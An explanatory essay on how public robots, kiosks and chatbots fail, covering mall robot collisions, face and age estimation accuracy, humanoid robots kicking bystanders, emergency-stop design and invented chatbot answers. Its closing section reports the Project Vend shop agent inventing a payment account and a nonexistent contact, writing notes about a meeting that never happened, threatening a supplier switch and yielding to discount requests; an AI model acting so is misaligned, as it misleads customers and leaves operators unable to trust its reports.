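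In July 2016 a K5 security robot and a 16-month-old boy came into contact at the Stanford Shopping Center in Palo Alto. IBTimes UK's *Security robot floors toddler at US shopping mall* dates the incident to 7 July, and The Stanford Daily's *Knightscope issues report on robot incident at Stanford Mall* (2016) to 8 July. Both sides agree that the boy fell. He had a bruised foot and a scraped leg but no serious injury, and the shopping centre took its robots out of service.

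The accounts differ on nearly everything else. The boy's mother said that the robot ran over his right foot (Fortune, 2016) and kept moving while he lay face down. According to the company's report, the boy ran towards the robot, which veered left to avoid him. He then ran backwards into its front, and it stopped. But in the company's description of the robot's video, reported in KTVU's *Shopping center docks security robots after child injured in accident*, the robot veers away and stops before the boy runs into it. The company's two versions therefore differ on whether the robot was still moving when the boy hit it, which is important for judging its sensors.

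The Stanford Daily also writes that Knightscope agreed the sensors had not registered an obstacle correctly. The passages it quotes from the company's report contain no such admission, and the robot must have detected the boy at some point because it veered to avoid him. The press accounts do not establish whether it lost track of him at close range or detected him throughout and failed to predict that he would turn round.

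Knightscope said that its K5 robots had covered more than 25,000 miles in more than 35,000 hours without any report of a similar incident. That averages about 0.7 miles per hour, well below walking pace, so the robots probably stood still for much of that time. The mother said a security guard had told her that the same robot had hurt another child days earlier, but Fortune does not confirm this second-hand claim.

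In July 2017 another K5 ended up in a fountain at Washington Harbour, an office and shopping complex in Washington, DC. Photographs and a security guard's account, which Vice reported, leave little doubt that this happened, but the cause is less certain. The Sydney Morning Herald's *Revealed* (2017) says the robot stumbled down steps into the water. Keating (2017), in *The 'suicidal robot' that drowned in a fountain didn't kill itself*, gives the manufacturer's explanation, based on the robot's stored data, that it skidded on loose bricks after an algorithm failed to detect the uneven surface.

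These accounts are compatible, since a robot could skid first and then go down the steps. Loose bricks are a plausible cause because they can look level to a sensor and move only under the robot's weight, but only the company had examined the data. A statement in Vice, apparently from the managers of the complex, called this an "initial phase" for finding and fixing bugs, so the public was walking around a robot that was still being tested.

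### When a robot loses its place

A robot that gives directions or drives around a hall needs to know where it is. GPS rarely works well enough indoors, so many robots compare their laser measurements with a stored map. Between comparisons, they count wheel turns to estimate how far they have moved. Small errors in this count build up quickly. If the robot's estimated heading is wrong by two degrees, its estimated position will be off by about 70 centimetres after it travels 20 metres.

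One common way to locate a robot is to keep thousands of guesses about its position. Each time the robot moves, the software shifts every guess by the same estimated distance. It then checks how well the latest scan fits the map from each guessed position, drops the poor guesses and copies the good ones. After a few rounds, the guesses cluster around one place, which is normally the right one.

If a staff member lifts the robot and carries it to another room, its wheels do not turn, so the software has no record of the move and all its guesses about the robot's position stay clustered around the old spot. None of them fits the new scan well, and copying the best ones cannot produce a guess in the right room. Engineers call this the kidnapped robot problem and use it to test whether a robot can recover. One remedy is to scatter new guesses across the whole map when the fit becomes poor.

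Public halls make recovery harder. Rows of identical exhibition stands can fit the same scan equally well, so the new guesses may cluster in the wrong aisle. A crowd can also hide the walls and pillars on the map, so the scanner measures mostly legs. The scan then fits the map poorly even if the robot's position estimate is correct, and software that reacts too readily may discard that estimate. The threshold for reacting involves the same trade-off between missed problems and false alarms.

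A lost robot may speak and drive as smoothly as before, so a visitor who asks for the toilets has no reason to doubt the answer. Position errors can also defeat a safety measure. If the developers marked the top of a staircase as a forbidden zone on the map, a robot whose position estimate is off by one metre will avoid a zone one metre from the real stairs. A separate sensor that detects the drop does not depend on the map.

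Kiosks can have a simpler version of the same fault. If staff move a kiosk to the opposite wall for an event without updating its stored location, it will send people left when they should go right.

### Who wants to interact?

Most robots infer what a person wants from distance and gaze, so they treat someone who stands close and looks at them as a likely user. In a public place, many people stand close and look for other reasons, so a robot can misjudge what they want even if it measures their position perfectly.

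*Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment* (Blair, Gregory and Foster, 2025) describes a three-day deployment of a robot in a large working church and visitor attraction in the UK. The robot was a Furhat, a tabletop head with a face projected onto a mask from inside. It asked departing visitors survey questions and answered questions about the church's history in six languages. A separate microphone stood on a plinth in front of it.

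The robot spoke first when someone's gaze suggested interest, but some visitors looked at it without wanting to talk. They kept looking, said nothing and eventually walked off. Others stood in front of the robot to read a large sign about the research and the data it collected. Visitors who saw them there assumed they would have to wait and did not approach. Tourists leaned on the microphone's plinth to photograph the building, and some entered the cordoned-off area that held the power cables.

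People who did want to talk caused different problems. Some filmed the conversation with their phones in front of their faces, which hid the features the robot's camera needed. Others mistook the microphone for a button and tapped it or picked it up. Tapping made loud noises in the recording, and moving the microphone disrupted the software that isolates a voice by direction, which needs to know where the microphone is. The robot could hold a conversation with only one person, but crowds gathered to watch, adding faces and voices for it to sort out.

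Children and adults touched the robot's face and head, which could have damaged the motors that hold the head in position. The researchers stepped in only once, when someone tried to roll the head. One group kept asking off-topic questions until the robot ended the conversation, as designed. A member of the group then called it "a whore". The exchange was abusive, but the robot's sensors had not failed.

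Many visitors never noticed the robot, and some avoided it on purpose. One was happy to speak to ChatGPT on a phone but did not want to be seen using AI in public. Another worried that the robot would break the quiet and draw attention. A robot that greets more people so that fewer overlook it will also bother more of the people who want to avoid it.

Blair and colleagues propose inexpensive remedies. A tablet could show what the robot has heard and let visitors choose a language. Glue could hold the microphone in place, and labels could identify it and discourage touching. A friendly sign could explain what the robot is for. Building software that better judges whether someone wants to talk would require recordings of real encounters from the robot's viewpoint, and the researchers know of no such collection for social robots in public spaces. Making one would raise questions about consent,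 especially in a church.

The fixed microphone should work, since it removes the cause of the problem. The sign is less certain to help, because the research sign drew people to stand in the robot's way, although its wording was long and technical. The researchers did not test any of the remedies, and none would help the robot tell a silent onlooker from a shy user. Their account rests on one observer's field notes, without video or counts, so it is useful as a list of the kinds of visitors to plan for but cannot show how common each kind is.

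### Kiosks that check faces or estimate age

Some kiosks compare a face with an identity document or estimate whether a customer is old enough to buy alcohol. Before doing either, the software has to find a face and get a usable picture of it.

Tests by the US Department of Homeland Security show that detecting a face can be less reliable than matching it. Nextgov's *TSA's facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025) reports on a test of airport identity checks with more than 1,600 volunteers. Capturing the face and matching it each worked more than 99% of the time, with no significant difference by age, gender, race or skin tone. Biometric Update reports that a prototype touchless check also matched faces well, but its software for deciding whether a photo contains a face was right only 88% to 97% of the time, depending on skin tone, race, gender and age. The TSA, the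 airport security agency, added a manual photo step that takes two or three seconds. An unstaffed kiosk could offer a button for taking the photo manually, but this would help only if visitors realise that the machine has not detected them.

The differences between groups depend heavily on the product. In a presentation on earlier trials, DHS S&T (2022), the research arm of the US Department of Homeland Security, reported that the best systems identified more than 98% of people in every group, but the median system missed its target for volunteers with darker skin. A buyer therefore cannot assume that a typical product matches the best published result.

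Lighting also has a large effect. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial programs that check whether a camera image shows a live person or a photo or mask. They photographed 634 volunteers with three smartphones and counted how often each program rejected a real face. The vendors had set their programs to reject about 1% of real faces, and the researchers allowed up to 3% on the worst phone. Seven of the nine programs met that limit in office light with staff helping. Four met it when volunteers took the picture themselves following on-screen instructions, and only one did in near-darkness.

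The team's statistical model predicts that a typical program would reject 14 of every 1,000 real people in office light with help, 28 without help and 54 in low light. The effect of help is less certain than that of low light, because the light in the unassisted test was also warmer and more frontal. In low light, one program rejected 66% of faces from an iPhone but 4% from a Samsung phone, so a vendor's figures from one camera may be a poor guide to how a kiosk with another will perform. The study did not measure how often each program made the opposite error of accepting a fake face.

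Good lighting may also reduce unequal treatment. *Lights, Camera, Matching* (2025) found that the accuracy gap between demographic groups shrank by roughly 30% to 58% when the compared photographs met certain brightness conditions. That result comes from matching existing photographs, so adding a lamp to a kiosk might help less.

#### Age estimates

Age checks use an explicit threshold. Because the software's estimates are imprecise, a shop with a legal age of 18 may ask for identification from everyone the software places below 25. The US standards institute NIST has tested such software on millions of official photographs. The August 2025 edition of *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) gives results for 33 programs. The share of 17-year-olds placed at 25 or older ranged from 1.9% to 52.2%. For the latest program from Yoti, a British company, it was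 6.7%. Raising the threshold to 28 cut that to 1.9%, but meant asking more adults for identification.

The errors also varied by sex and region of birth. Yoti's program placed 0.8% of boys aged 14 to 17 at 25 or older, compared with 5.6% of girls. One 2023 program from Neurotechnology made the same error for 6% of 17-year-old males born in Eastern Europe and 84% of those born in West Africa. The company's next version reduced the West African figure to 10%, but the figure for East Asia stayed at about 37%. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that average errors and differences between groups are falling among the newest entries in NIST's May 2026 update.

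NIST's border photographs are the most similar to those a kiosk takes. They are webcam pictures taken in a hurry, often with a tilted head or a bright background. For people aged 18 to 24, about two-thirds of the programs had a larger average error on these than on photographs from immigration offices. Yoti's average error rose from 3.3 to 4.3 years. Most programs rarely failed to process a photograph, but one from Jumio failed on 4.3% of the border pictures, compared with 0.2% of the office ones.

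A public kiosk may do even worse than the border results suggest. An officer pointed the webcam at each traveller, and Hanaoka and colleagues removed pictures in which software found a second face. A kiosk in a queue has nobody to aim its camera, which will often capture several faces. The estimate from a single picture can also be misleading. In a 60-second video of one of the researchers, the estimates changed considerably even while he sat nearly still, and tended to be higher when he wore thick-rimmed glasses.

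A camera's height can determine whether a person's face is in view, although neither NIST's age report nor the study by Howard and colleagues measures this effect separately. Suppose a kiosk's camera is 1.5 metres above the floor and can see 25 degrees above and below the horizontal. At arm's length, about 60 centimetres away, the lowest point in view is 1.22 metres above the floor. The eyes of a seated wheelchair user at 1.2 metres would be just below the picture, and a child's at one metre would be well below it. Moving back to 1.5 metres from the camera would bring both into view, but neither person could then reach the touchscreen.

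## How robot movement harms or startles bystanders

Detecting a person protects them only if the software that moves the robot's limbs uses that information. Many robots that dance or gesture in public swing their arms and legs without checking whether anyone is near.

### Fixed routines, responsive movement and remote control

A fixed dance routine is a stored list of joint positions with a time for each one. Engineers often make it by recording a human dancer, and the robot plays it back. A legged robot makes small corrections to stay upright, using sensors that measure its tilt and the pressure on its feet. But these sensors measure only the robot's own body, so the dance continues unchanged when a child walks up.

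Responsive movement depends on what the robot senses about the people around it. For example, a delivery robot might slow down when its laser scanner detects legs ahead. The scanner can miss people, and even when it detects someone, the robot needs time to react and brake.

When a person controls a robot remotely with a gamepad, a phone or a suit that records body movements, safety depends on what the operator can see and how quickly commands reach the robot. A video from China in December 2025 shows a Unitree G1 humanoid robot kicking a man while copying human movements. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) calls him an engineer. Mugglehead's *Martial arts tech fail* calls him a martial artist, says he was wearing the suit himself and blames a delay in the robot's response. Neither source gives the length of the delay, but the explanation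 is plausible. If the robot runs 0.3 seconds behind and the man steps towards it at one metre per second after his kick, he is 30 centimetres closer when the robot kicks.

Many robots combine these kinds of control. The X2, a 1.31-metre humanoid from the Chinese company AgiBot, comes with a gamepad. According to its manual, the operator steers the robot with the joysticks, but pressing certain buttons together starts a stored wave, handshake or punch. Because the stored routine determines where the fist goes, a robot under remote control can still injure someone with a fixed movement.

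A routine that runs exactly as programmed can still injure someone, because its designers assumed that the space around the robot would be empty. The routine specifies where the robot's hand should be at each moment, and if the hand falls behind, the motor controller applies more force to catch up. A person's head in the way slows the hand just as friction would, so the controller pushes harder, up to whatever limit the engineers set. Afterwards, the robot's log might show every joint close to its planned position and no fault.

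### The dancing robot in a California restaurant

The Chinese restaurant chain Haidilao uses a humanoid robot to entertain customers at its hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California. A video that spread in March 2026 shows the robot dancing next to a table, slapping the tabletop and sending chopsticks and sauce flying. *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware at Haidilao* (Ngo, 2026) reports that the incident happened a few weeks earlier. One employee grabbed the robot from behind while trying to open its control app. Two more joined in, and all three had to keep ducking to avoid its arms. KTVU's *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant* adds that the robot kept marching in place while they held it, then froze mid-move when staff deactivated it. No injuries were reported, and an employee said the damage was a few spilled sauces.

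eWeek's *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying* quotes Haidilao's statement that the robot "was not malfunctioning or out of control" and that its movements were preprogrammed. The company said staff had brought the robot closer to a table than usual at a guest's request, and that the limited space had affected its movement. It also called the robot "part of a pilot set-up", according to SFist (2026).

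An employee gave The Mercury News a somewhat different explanation. The Daily Beast's *Restaurant Staff Struggle to Restrain Dancing Robot Causing Dining Room Chaos* quotes the employee as saying someone had "pressed the 'crazy dance' in a tight space". Other outlets, including ABC7 News in *Dancing robot restrained by staff at Cupertino restaurant after causing chaos* (2026), repeated this but relied on the same newspaper, so their reports do not confirm it independently. Both explanations could be true, since staff could have moved the robot at a guest's request and then pressed the wrong button.

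The denial of a malfunction is probably correct in the narrow sense. The robot's movements look like a dance, and a dance that is safe in an open space will hit a table within reach. However, both explanations come from the restaurant, which has published no log, and KTVU says it is still unclear whether a software glitch played a part.

The claim that the robot was not out of control is much harder to accept. Fox Business' *Restaurant robot goes haywire, sends tableware flying* reports that it kept going for another minute after hitting the table, while staff tried to stop it. Even if every joint followed the program, the robot failed, because staff must be able to stop a machine in a dining room. By Haidilao's account, the robot was also used outside its operating conditions, since it was placed somewhere it did not normally work because a guest asked.

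Critics focused on how hard the robot was to stop. In *Watch this restaurant robot malfunction and scatter tableware during live performance*, Jacobs quotes a commenter who asked, "Why isn't there a big red power off button on its back?" TechCentral.ie's *The robot didn’t go rogue* argues that turning a robot off has to be obvious, immediate and practised, and should not depend on one employee's phone.

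The robot may have had an emergency stop. The American Bazaar reports that it appears to be an AgiBot X2 and suggests that staff might not have known how to use its kill switch. No source confirms the model, but if it was an X2, the manual says the operator has to press L1, R1 and Create together on the gamepad to trigger the emergency stop. An employee who had never learned this combination would be unlikely to find it while dodging the robot's arms.

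The manual also helps explain why three adults struggled to restrain a robot that weighs about 35 kilograms. In its stable standing mode, the X2 strongly resists anything that disturbs its joints, including an employee pulling on it, and returns to its posture. AgiBot prohibits people from intervening directly while the robot is moving. The rule is sensible, but it leaves staff who don't have the gamepad little choice except to stand back.

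The critics were therefore right that staff needed an easier way to stop the robot, but a button that cut its power could have made things worse. On an X2, the emergency stop removes the force from every joint, so the robot collapses. In a hot pot restaurant, it could have landed on a diner or pulled a pot of boiling broth off the table. The robot in the video froze upright, so staff probably ended the dance some other way, perhaps with a command that locked its joints.

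### The kick at a show in Xinjiang

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot kicked a boy in the abdomen at an amusement park in the Urumqi Botanical Garden, in China's Xinjiang region. The robot was performing martial arts moves near children without clear barriers, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536*. The boy crouched in pain, but his mother said he was not seriously hurt. She complained that staff were slow to react, according to a Shanghai Daily report that NDTV quotes. The robot was probably a Unitree G1, which weighs about 32 kilograms. According to the database, the exact cause has not been established.

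Press accounts differ on who or what was controlling the robot. The Blaze describes a routine in which the kick came after seven seconds, but adds that the robot then backed away slowly and was "likely being controlled in some manner". Futurism implies that the robot was under remote control but gives no basis for this. The subheading of *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) says engineers said the robot functioned "as intended", but the article names no engineers and does not mention the claim again.

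These descriptions could all be true. An operator could have started a stored kick with a button and then used a joystick to steer the robot away. The kick could also have "functioned as intended" if the foot followed its programmed path. That would rule out a motor fault, but the show would still have been unsafe because the path went through a space that a child could enter.

Reports also differ on how the boy came within the robot's reach. Futurism says he did nothing wrong and was in the wrong place, while BroBible's *Another Dancing Humanoid Robot Struck A Child* says he moved in close during the performance. Both can be right, since it is normal for a young child to approach a robot wearing a clown wig, and the organisers should have expected it.

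A log of the operator's commands would help more than the video. If the operator triggered the kick while the boy was already in range, the park needs a rule about when to start such moves and an operator with a clear view of the audience. If the kick was part of a longer routine, the operator may not have chosen when it happened, and watching the audience would help only if they could interrupt the routine quickly. In either case, a barrier beyond the robot's reach would have kept the boy out of range.

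### A gesture that hit a visitor

Axelsson and colleagues describe a milder incident at a conference, where a humanoid robot with a built-in tablet gave information in the foyer. A visitor asked about the conference, and the robot answered aloud and showed a long list of further options on its tablet. While the visitor stood close to scroll through the list, the robot gestured and its arm hit them. The contact did not hurt, but it surprised the visitor, who had not been watching the robot's earlier small, random movements. The robot carried on without acknowledging it, which made the encounter feel "surreal".

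The cause was a conflict between the robot's arm gestures and its tablet, which probably each worked well on their own. Gestures make a talking robot look livelier, and a tablet is easier to use than speech in a noisy foyer. But people using the tablet have to stand within reach of the arms and look at the screen instead of the arms. Testers who tried the speech and the tablet separately would miss the conflict.

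The tablet could supply the missing information, because each touch shows that a person is within arm's reach. The software could keep the arms still from the moment the screen shows options until several seconds after the last touch. Engineers can also program a robot to stop if a motor needs more force than the gesture should require, which usually means the arm has hit something. This limits the force of a collision and can trigger an apology, but the robot stops only after contact.

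Robots can also frighten people without touching them, and a log of collisions would not record these incidents. Jacobs mentions a robot in Macau that police officers escorted away after it startled an elderly woman.

### A child burned by soup

On 14 November 2026, a young boy suffered second-degree burns to his arm at a restaurant in Pocheon, South Korea, when he collided with a serving robot and the hot short-rib soup it was carrying spilled on him. The Korea Daily's *Serving Robot Accident* (2026) says security camera footage, broadcast by a television programme on 26 November, shows the boy walking towards the robot, looking back for a moment and continuing without facing forward. He needed treatment twice in one week, and doctors advised monitoring the burn for a year.

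His guardian said the boy had not been running or playing, and called for covers, guards and lower placement of hot dishes. The guardian is discussing compensation with the restaurant's insurer and is reportedly pursuing a criminal complaint. The newspaper report does not include an account from the restaurant or the manufacturer, or whether the robot detected the boy or braked.

Braking might not have prevented the burn. A child looking backwards can walk into a stationary robot and knock over a bowl. Hard braking can also spill soup by itself. Suppose a robot travelling at 0.6 metres per second slows evenly to a stop in 0.3 seconds. Its deceleration is 2 metres per second squared, about a fifth of gravity, which tilts the surface of the soup by about 11 degrees. In a bowl 16 centimetres wide, the soup rises about 1.6 centimetres at the front edge, and sloshing can carry it higher.

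A tight lid deals with both problems, so it is the most useful of the guardian's suggestions. The benefit of placing the soup lower is less clear, because this would make the robot harder to tip over and keep the soup below an adult's waist, but a low shelf may be level with a small child's chest or arms. The robot could also travel more slowly with hot liquids, which would let it brake gently and still stop in a short distance.

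### How much distance a moving robot needs

A robot that reacts to people needs enough space to stop before they meet. Suppose a person walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second, a brisk pace, while the robot swings an arm towards them at 2 metres per second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes the arm evenly to a standstill in 0.3 seconds. The required separation is the sum of three distances:

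- The person keeps walking for the full 0.4 seconds, so they cover 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 metres.
- The arm moves at full speed during the reaction time and covers 2 × 0.1 = 0.20 metres.
- During braking, the arm's average speed is half its starting speed, so it covers ½ × 2 × 0.3 = 0.30 metres.

The total is 1.14 metres. More than half of it comes from the person's own movement, which the robot cannot control. Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter most:

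| Change | Person (m) | Arm before braking (m) | Arm while braking (m) | Total (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.14 |
| Child runs at 3 m/s | 1.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.70 |
| System reacts in 0.5 s | 1.28 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 2.58 |
| Arm moves at 0.5 m/s | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

A slow reaction adds the most risk, because the person and the arm both keep moving at full speed until the software responds. Waiting for several camera images to give the same result can by itself delay the response by half a second.

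The calculation has the same form as the one for industrial robots in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification whose requirements are now in the current standard, ISO 10218-2:2025. That formula also adds together the distances the person and the robot travel before and during braking. It then adds allowances for how far a hand or other body part can get past the sensor before detection, and for errors in the positions of the person and the robot. The 1.14 metres is therefore a minimum, and engineers still have to add these allowances to it.

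Allowances for reach and sensor error can add a lot to the distance a robot needs to keep from people. If a scanner at shin height detects a visitor's legs, an outstretched hand may already be 0.85 metres closer to the robot. Adding that and 0.10 metres for sensor error brings the distance to 2.09 metres, measured from the robot's moving hand. If the software measures from the robot's body instead, engineers also need to allow for the robot's own reach. The basic X2's arm is 0.44 metres long without a hand, which brings the total to 2.53 metres. This figure is cautious because an arm already at full stretch cannot move another half metre outwards unless the whole robot moves.

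The formula does not help when a robot runs a fixed routine without reacting to people, because it will not brake for them. Organisers instead need a barrier beyond the furthest point that any limb can reach, with extra room in case the robot drifts or falls. In its X2 manual, AgiBot recommends a clear area at least one metre in radius around the robot. Elsewhere in the manual, it says people should keep only 50 centimetres from the robot's working area, but in another edition it gives that distance as one metre. Even a one-metre radius may be too small for a fall, because a robot 1.31 metres tall can land with its head more than a metre from its feet.

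Users of a robot with a touchscreen cannot stay 1.14 metres away either, because they have to reach the screen. The robot's arms need to stay still or move so slowly and weakly that contact does no harm. Slowing the arms helps a great deal, because halving their speed cuts their kinetic energy to a quarter.

### Emergency stops and falling robots

An emergency stop is a control that brings a machine to a safe state at once, whatever its software is doing. On a wheeled robot, it can cut power to the motors and let mechanical brakes hold the wheels, so the robot stands still without power.

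A two-legged robot needs power to stay upright. Its weight sits high above two small feet, and motors in its ankles, knees and hips constantly correct its balance. When the power goes, the joints become slack and the robot falls in an uncontrolled direction. The emergency stop or a flat battery can cause this. AgiBot therefore tells X2 owners to use a protective frame and to press the emergency stop only in an emergency. A restaurant that wants a robot to dance among its tables is unlikely to put a frame around it.

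Some robots soften the fall by using their motors to slow it. The RBQ, a four-legged robot from the Korean company Rainbow Robotics, has a stop button on its rear that makes every joint resist movement and ignore further commands. Rainbow Robotics warns that the robot may still sink to the ground under its own weight. In its instructions, the University of Melbourne says that a similar command drops its robot dog to the floor, sometimes loudly. Four-legged robots spread their weight and keep their bodies low, so they have less far to fall than humanoids.

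A better emergency stop for a humanoid would halt the arms first, lower the body into a stable crouch and then cut the power. This sequence relies on working software, but an emergency stop has to work even when the software has failed. Designers can add a separate timer that cuts the power if the robot has not finished crouching within, say, two seconds. If the software has frozen, the robot still falls, but its arms cannot keep swinging indefinitely.

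Robots also need a separate response to falls. Futurism describes another G1 that lost its balance and fell during a performance in China earlier in 2026, then thrashed its limbs, giving a man a bloody nose. A fallen robot no longer needs to balance, so its software should detect the fall and stop driving the joints. The RBQ can stop automatically when it detects a fall.

A wireless stop button raises a similar problem. A robot should stop if it loses contact with the button, because otherwise the button could be useless without anyone knowing. But if a two-legged robot cuts power immediately, a brief radio fault would make it fall. Qualcomm gave this kind of explanation for the humanoid that collapsed on stage at Computex, saying it had responded as designed to a communication glitch.

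A stop button on the robot's back is easy to see, but pressing it means reaching past moving arms. A second button on a wall or on an attendant's belt avoids that. For a long dance routine, an attendant could instead hold down a switch that stops the robot when released. Staff still need to practise, and to keep clear even after pressing the button. Rainbow Robotics advises allowing up to about a metre of stopping distance for the RBQ on flat ground, and more on slopes. Another Rainbow Robotics guide, *E‑Stop Basics*, tells operators to check that the button halts movement before they drive the robot.

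A phone app is a poor substitute for any of these controls. The employee has to find the phone, unlock it, open the app and find the right command, perhaps with wet or sauce-covered fingers. The command then passes through the phone's software, a wireless connection and the robot's software, any of which can fail. If all this takes ten seconds, an arm moving at 2 metres per second would travel 20 metres in that time, compared with half a metre in the separation calculation. On the X2, app commands also have lower priority than gamepad commands. An app can be convenient for choosing the next dance, but stopping the robot requires a physical button that anyone nearby can find and press without looking at a screen.

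## How the software chooses wrong replies and actions

A public-facing system can recognize a question correctly, detect who asked it and still give a wrong answer. Its replies come from a script, a language model or both, and the two fail in different ways.

### Scripts and generated replies

In a scripted system, people write every reply in advance, each for a request they expect. The software matches the visitor's words to one of those requests, often by looking for keywords, and gives the matching reply. When nothing matches, it gives a default reply such as "Sorry, I didn't understand that." Some scripts form a decision tree, in which each answer from the visitor determines the next question.

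The ways a script can fail are fairly easy to list. A keyword can trigger the wrong reply, so a visitor who says "I've found the toilets, but where's the café?" hears where the toilets are. A sensible question may have no reply, or the reply may be out of date because the café has moved. The fallback line can keep sending a visitor round the same loop. Staff can look for all of these before opening day, because the replies exist as a document. If a kiosk has 60 replies, a curator can read them all in one short sitting. The number of possible conversations is much larger (ten turns with five options each allow almost ten million), but a person has written every reply the kiosk can give.

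Nobody can read every reply a language model could give in advance. A model that chooses from 50,000 word fragments could in principle produce about 10<sup>94</sup> sequences of 20 fragments. Most are gibberish that it would almost never produce, but there are still far too many sensible ones to list. Many systems also choose somewhat randomly among the likely fragments, so the same question can get a good answer in one test and a bad one in the next.

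A model can handle questions that no scriptwriter foresaw, phrased in ways that no keyword list covers, but it can also embarrass its operator in many more ways. Axelsson and colleagues, discussing the robot that replied "I love you, too", note that scripted robots also mishear people and give unfitting replies, but a scripted museum robot might never have been given that sentence to say.

### How a model fills a gap with inventions

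The robot built for trials on public transport shows how readily a model answers questions it has no information about. Axelsson and colleagues gave the model background details about its role in their experiment. In early tests, when they asked it why it was in the vehicle, it consistently made up details about the experiment. When they asked who the researchers were, it gave names and email addresses of nonexistent people, and it also described research questions nobody had told it about.

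A language model has no separate store of facts to consult before it speaks. Suppose its instructions say that it is a friendly robot in a university study on a bus, and a passenger asks who runs the study. It might produce an answer like this:

1. The model receives the instructions and the question as one piece of text and calculates how likely each word fragment is to come next. In the texts it learned from, an answer usually follows a question like this, so "The study" may score much higher than "I don't know".
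2. The software adds "The study" to the text and runs the model again. After a few rounds the text reads "The study is led by Dr", and hardly anything except a name can follow.
3. The instructions contain no name, so the model spreads its probability over many common surnames. The software still has to choose one, say "Lindqvist".
4. The passenger asks for an email address. The model now has a surname and a university to work with, and addresses usually follow a pattern, so it produces one that looks entirely normal.

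The software never checks whether Dr Lindqvist exists. The later details can even look more certain than the earlier ones, because the invented surname largely determines the address. Developers can train a model to admit ignorance, which makes "I don't know" more likely at the first step. But a model with a few true facts about the study can easily mix them with false ones, and passengers can't tell them apart. A passenger who wanted to withdraw from the experiment might have written to an address that nobody monitors.

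The team told the model not to make up details about the experiment, but this conflicted with its job of answering questions the team had not prepared for. They could have added the researchers' real names to the instructions, but the next passenger might have asked who was paying for the study or how long it would keep the recordings. Axelsson and colleagues compare this to the qualification problem in AI research, the impossibility of listing every condition that could matter to a rule. Going back to having a human operator type each answer meant long delays.

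### Replies that don't suit the listener or the place

A reply can also fail when nothing serious in it is made up. In another account by Axelsson and colleagues, elderly people in a rest home talked to a robot that was meant to be a good listener. One described an overseas holiday for about 30 seconds. The robot acknowledged the story, said it liked the destination too, and asked what the speaker thought of the cultural landmarks. The participant said "Huh?" and changed the subject.

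The question was relevant, but it came at the end of a reply that took about ten seconds to speak. At an ordinary pace that is some 25 words, which is short on a screen but a lot to take in by ear, especially for someone with poor hearing. Axelsson and colleagues suggest that a much simpler prompt, such as "You drove a car?", would have served the speaker better. They add that telling the model to be brief does not guarantee simpler questions. Ordinary software can enforce a word limit, but if it just cuts off the end of the reply, it removes the question.

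The wine robot in the supermarket failed because it had no record of where the bottles stood. Axelsson and colleagues point out that a language model would have made the conversation more fluent without supplying the bottles' locations. It might also have been worse for the customer, because a model with no shelf data can still name a shelf, possibly the wrong one. The shop would have had to connect the robot to a shelf plan and update the plan whenever staff moved the wine.

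So the transit robot needed a way to withhold an answer, the listening robot needed to give a shorter one, and the wine robot needed more information. A better model might have helped the first two, but it would not have helped the wine robot.

### The supermarket assistant that talked about its mother

In February 2026, customers of Woolworths, Australia's largest supermarket chain, reported that its online assistant, Olive, was talking about its "mother" and giving other personal-sounding details. Olive uses a language model, but these remarks were probably scripted, unlike the transit robot's inventions. According to The Conversation, a site where academics write about the news, a Woolworths spokesperson indicated that people had written the lines several years earlier. An old decision tree seems to have responded with a matching "fun fact" when a customer typed something that looked like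 a date of birth. Woolworths has since removed the lines.

Someone could have found this kind of failure by reading the script. A script's replies are easy to list, but that helps little if nobody rereads the list when the company adds a language model on top. A joke that suited a simple chatbot can also sound much stranger coming from a system that otherwise converses fluently.

Olive also gave wrong prices for basic items. When the article's author asked what a product cost, Olive checked whether it was in stock and explained the pickup fees. The article's explanation for the wrong prices is that a language model has no access to current prices unless developers connect it to a live database, and that a weak connection can produce old ones. This is plausible, but Woolworths does not appear to have confirmed it. A missing price, an old price and an invented price would each need a different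 fix, and a customer at the checkout could not tell which had occurred.

### An AI shopkeeper

Errors can do more harm when software acts on its own replies. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems, put the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The model chose what to stock, set prices, searched the web for suppliers and dealt with customers by text message, while Andon Labs' staff did the physical work. Developers call such a system an agent because it takes a series of actions towards a goal instead of only answering questions.

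For a time, the agent told customers to send their payments to an account it had invented. It probably filled in the account details the same way the transit robot filled in an email address, but here customers could have lost money. It also quoted prices for tungsten cubes, which were popular with the staff, without finding out what they cost, and sold them at a loss. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind.

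Customers easily talked the agent into discounts. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off. When an employee pointed out that they made up 99% of its customers, the agent agreed and announced that it would end the discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to agree to requests. This is a guess, but it is consistent with the errors, most of which favoured whoever was asking.

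On 31 March 2025, the agent said it had discussed restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. No such person existed, and when a real employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find another supplier. The next morning it offered to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Its notes then recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never took place. After that, it explained its behaviour as an April Fool's joke and went back to normal. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode. The invented meeting is more worrying for an operator than the offer to deliver goods, because the agent relied on its notes to keep track of a history too long for it to process at once.

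#### What changed in the second phase

Anthropic's follow-up, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), reports much better results with the newer models Claude Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5. The business now rarely had a week in which it lost money, and it expanded to New York and London. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, check prices and delivery times in a web browser, and collect payment before ordering. It still couldn't pay suppliers itself, so a person had to approve every purchase.

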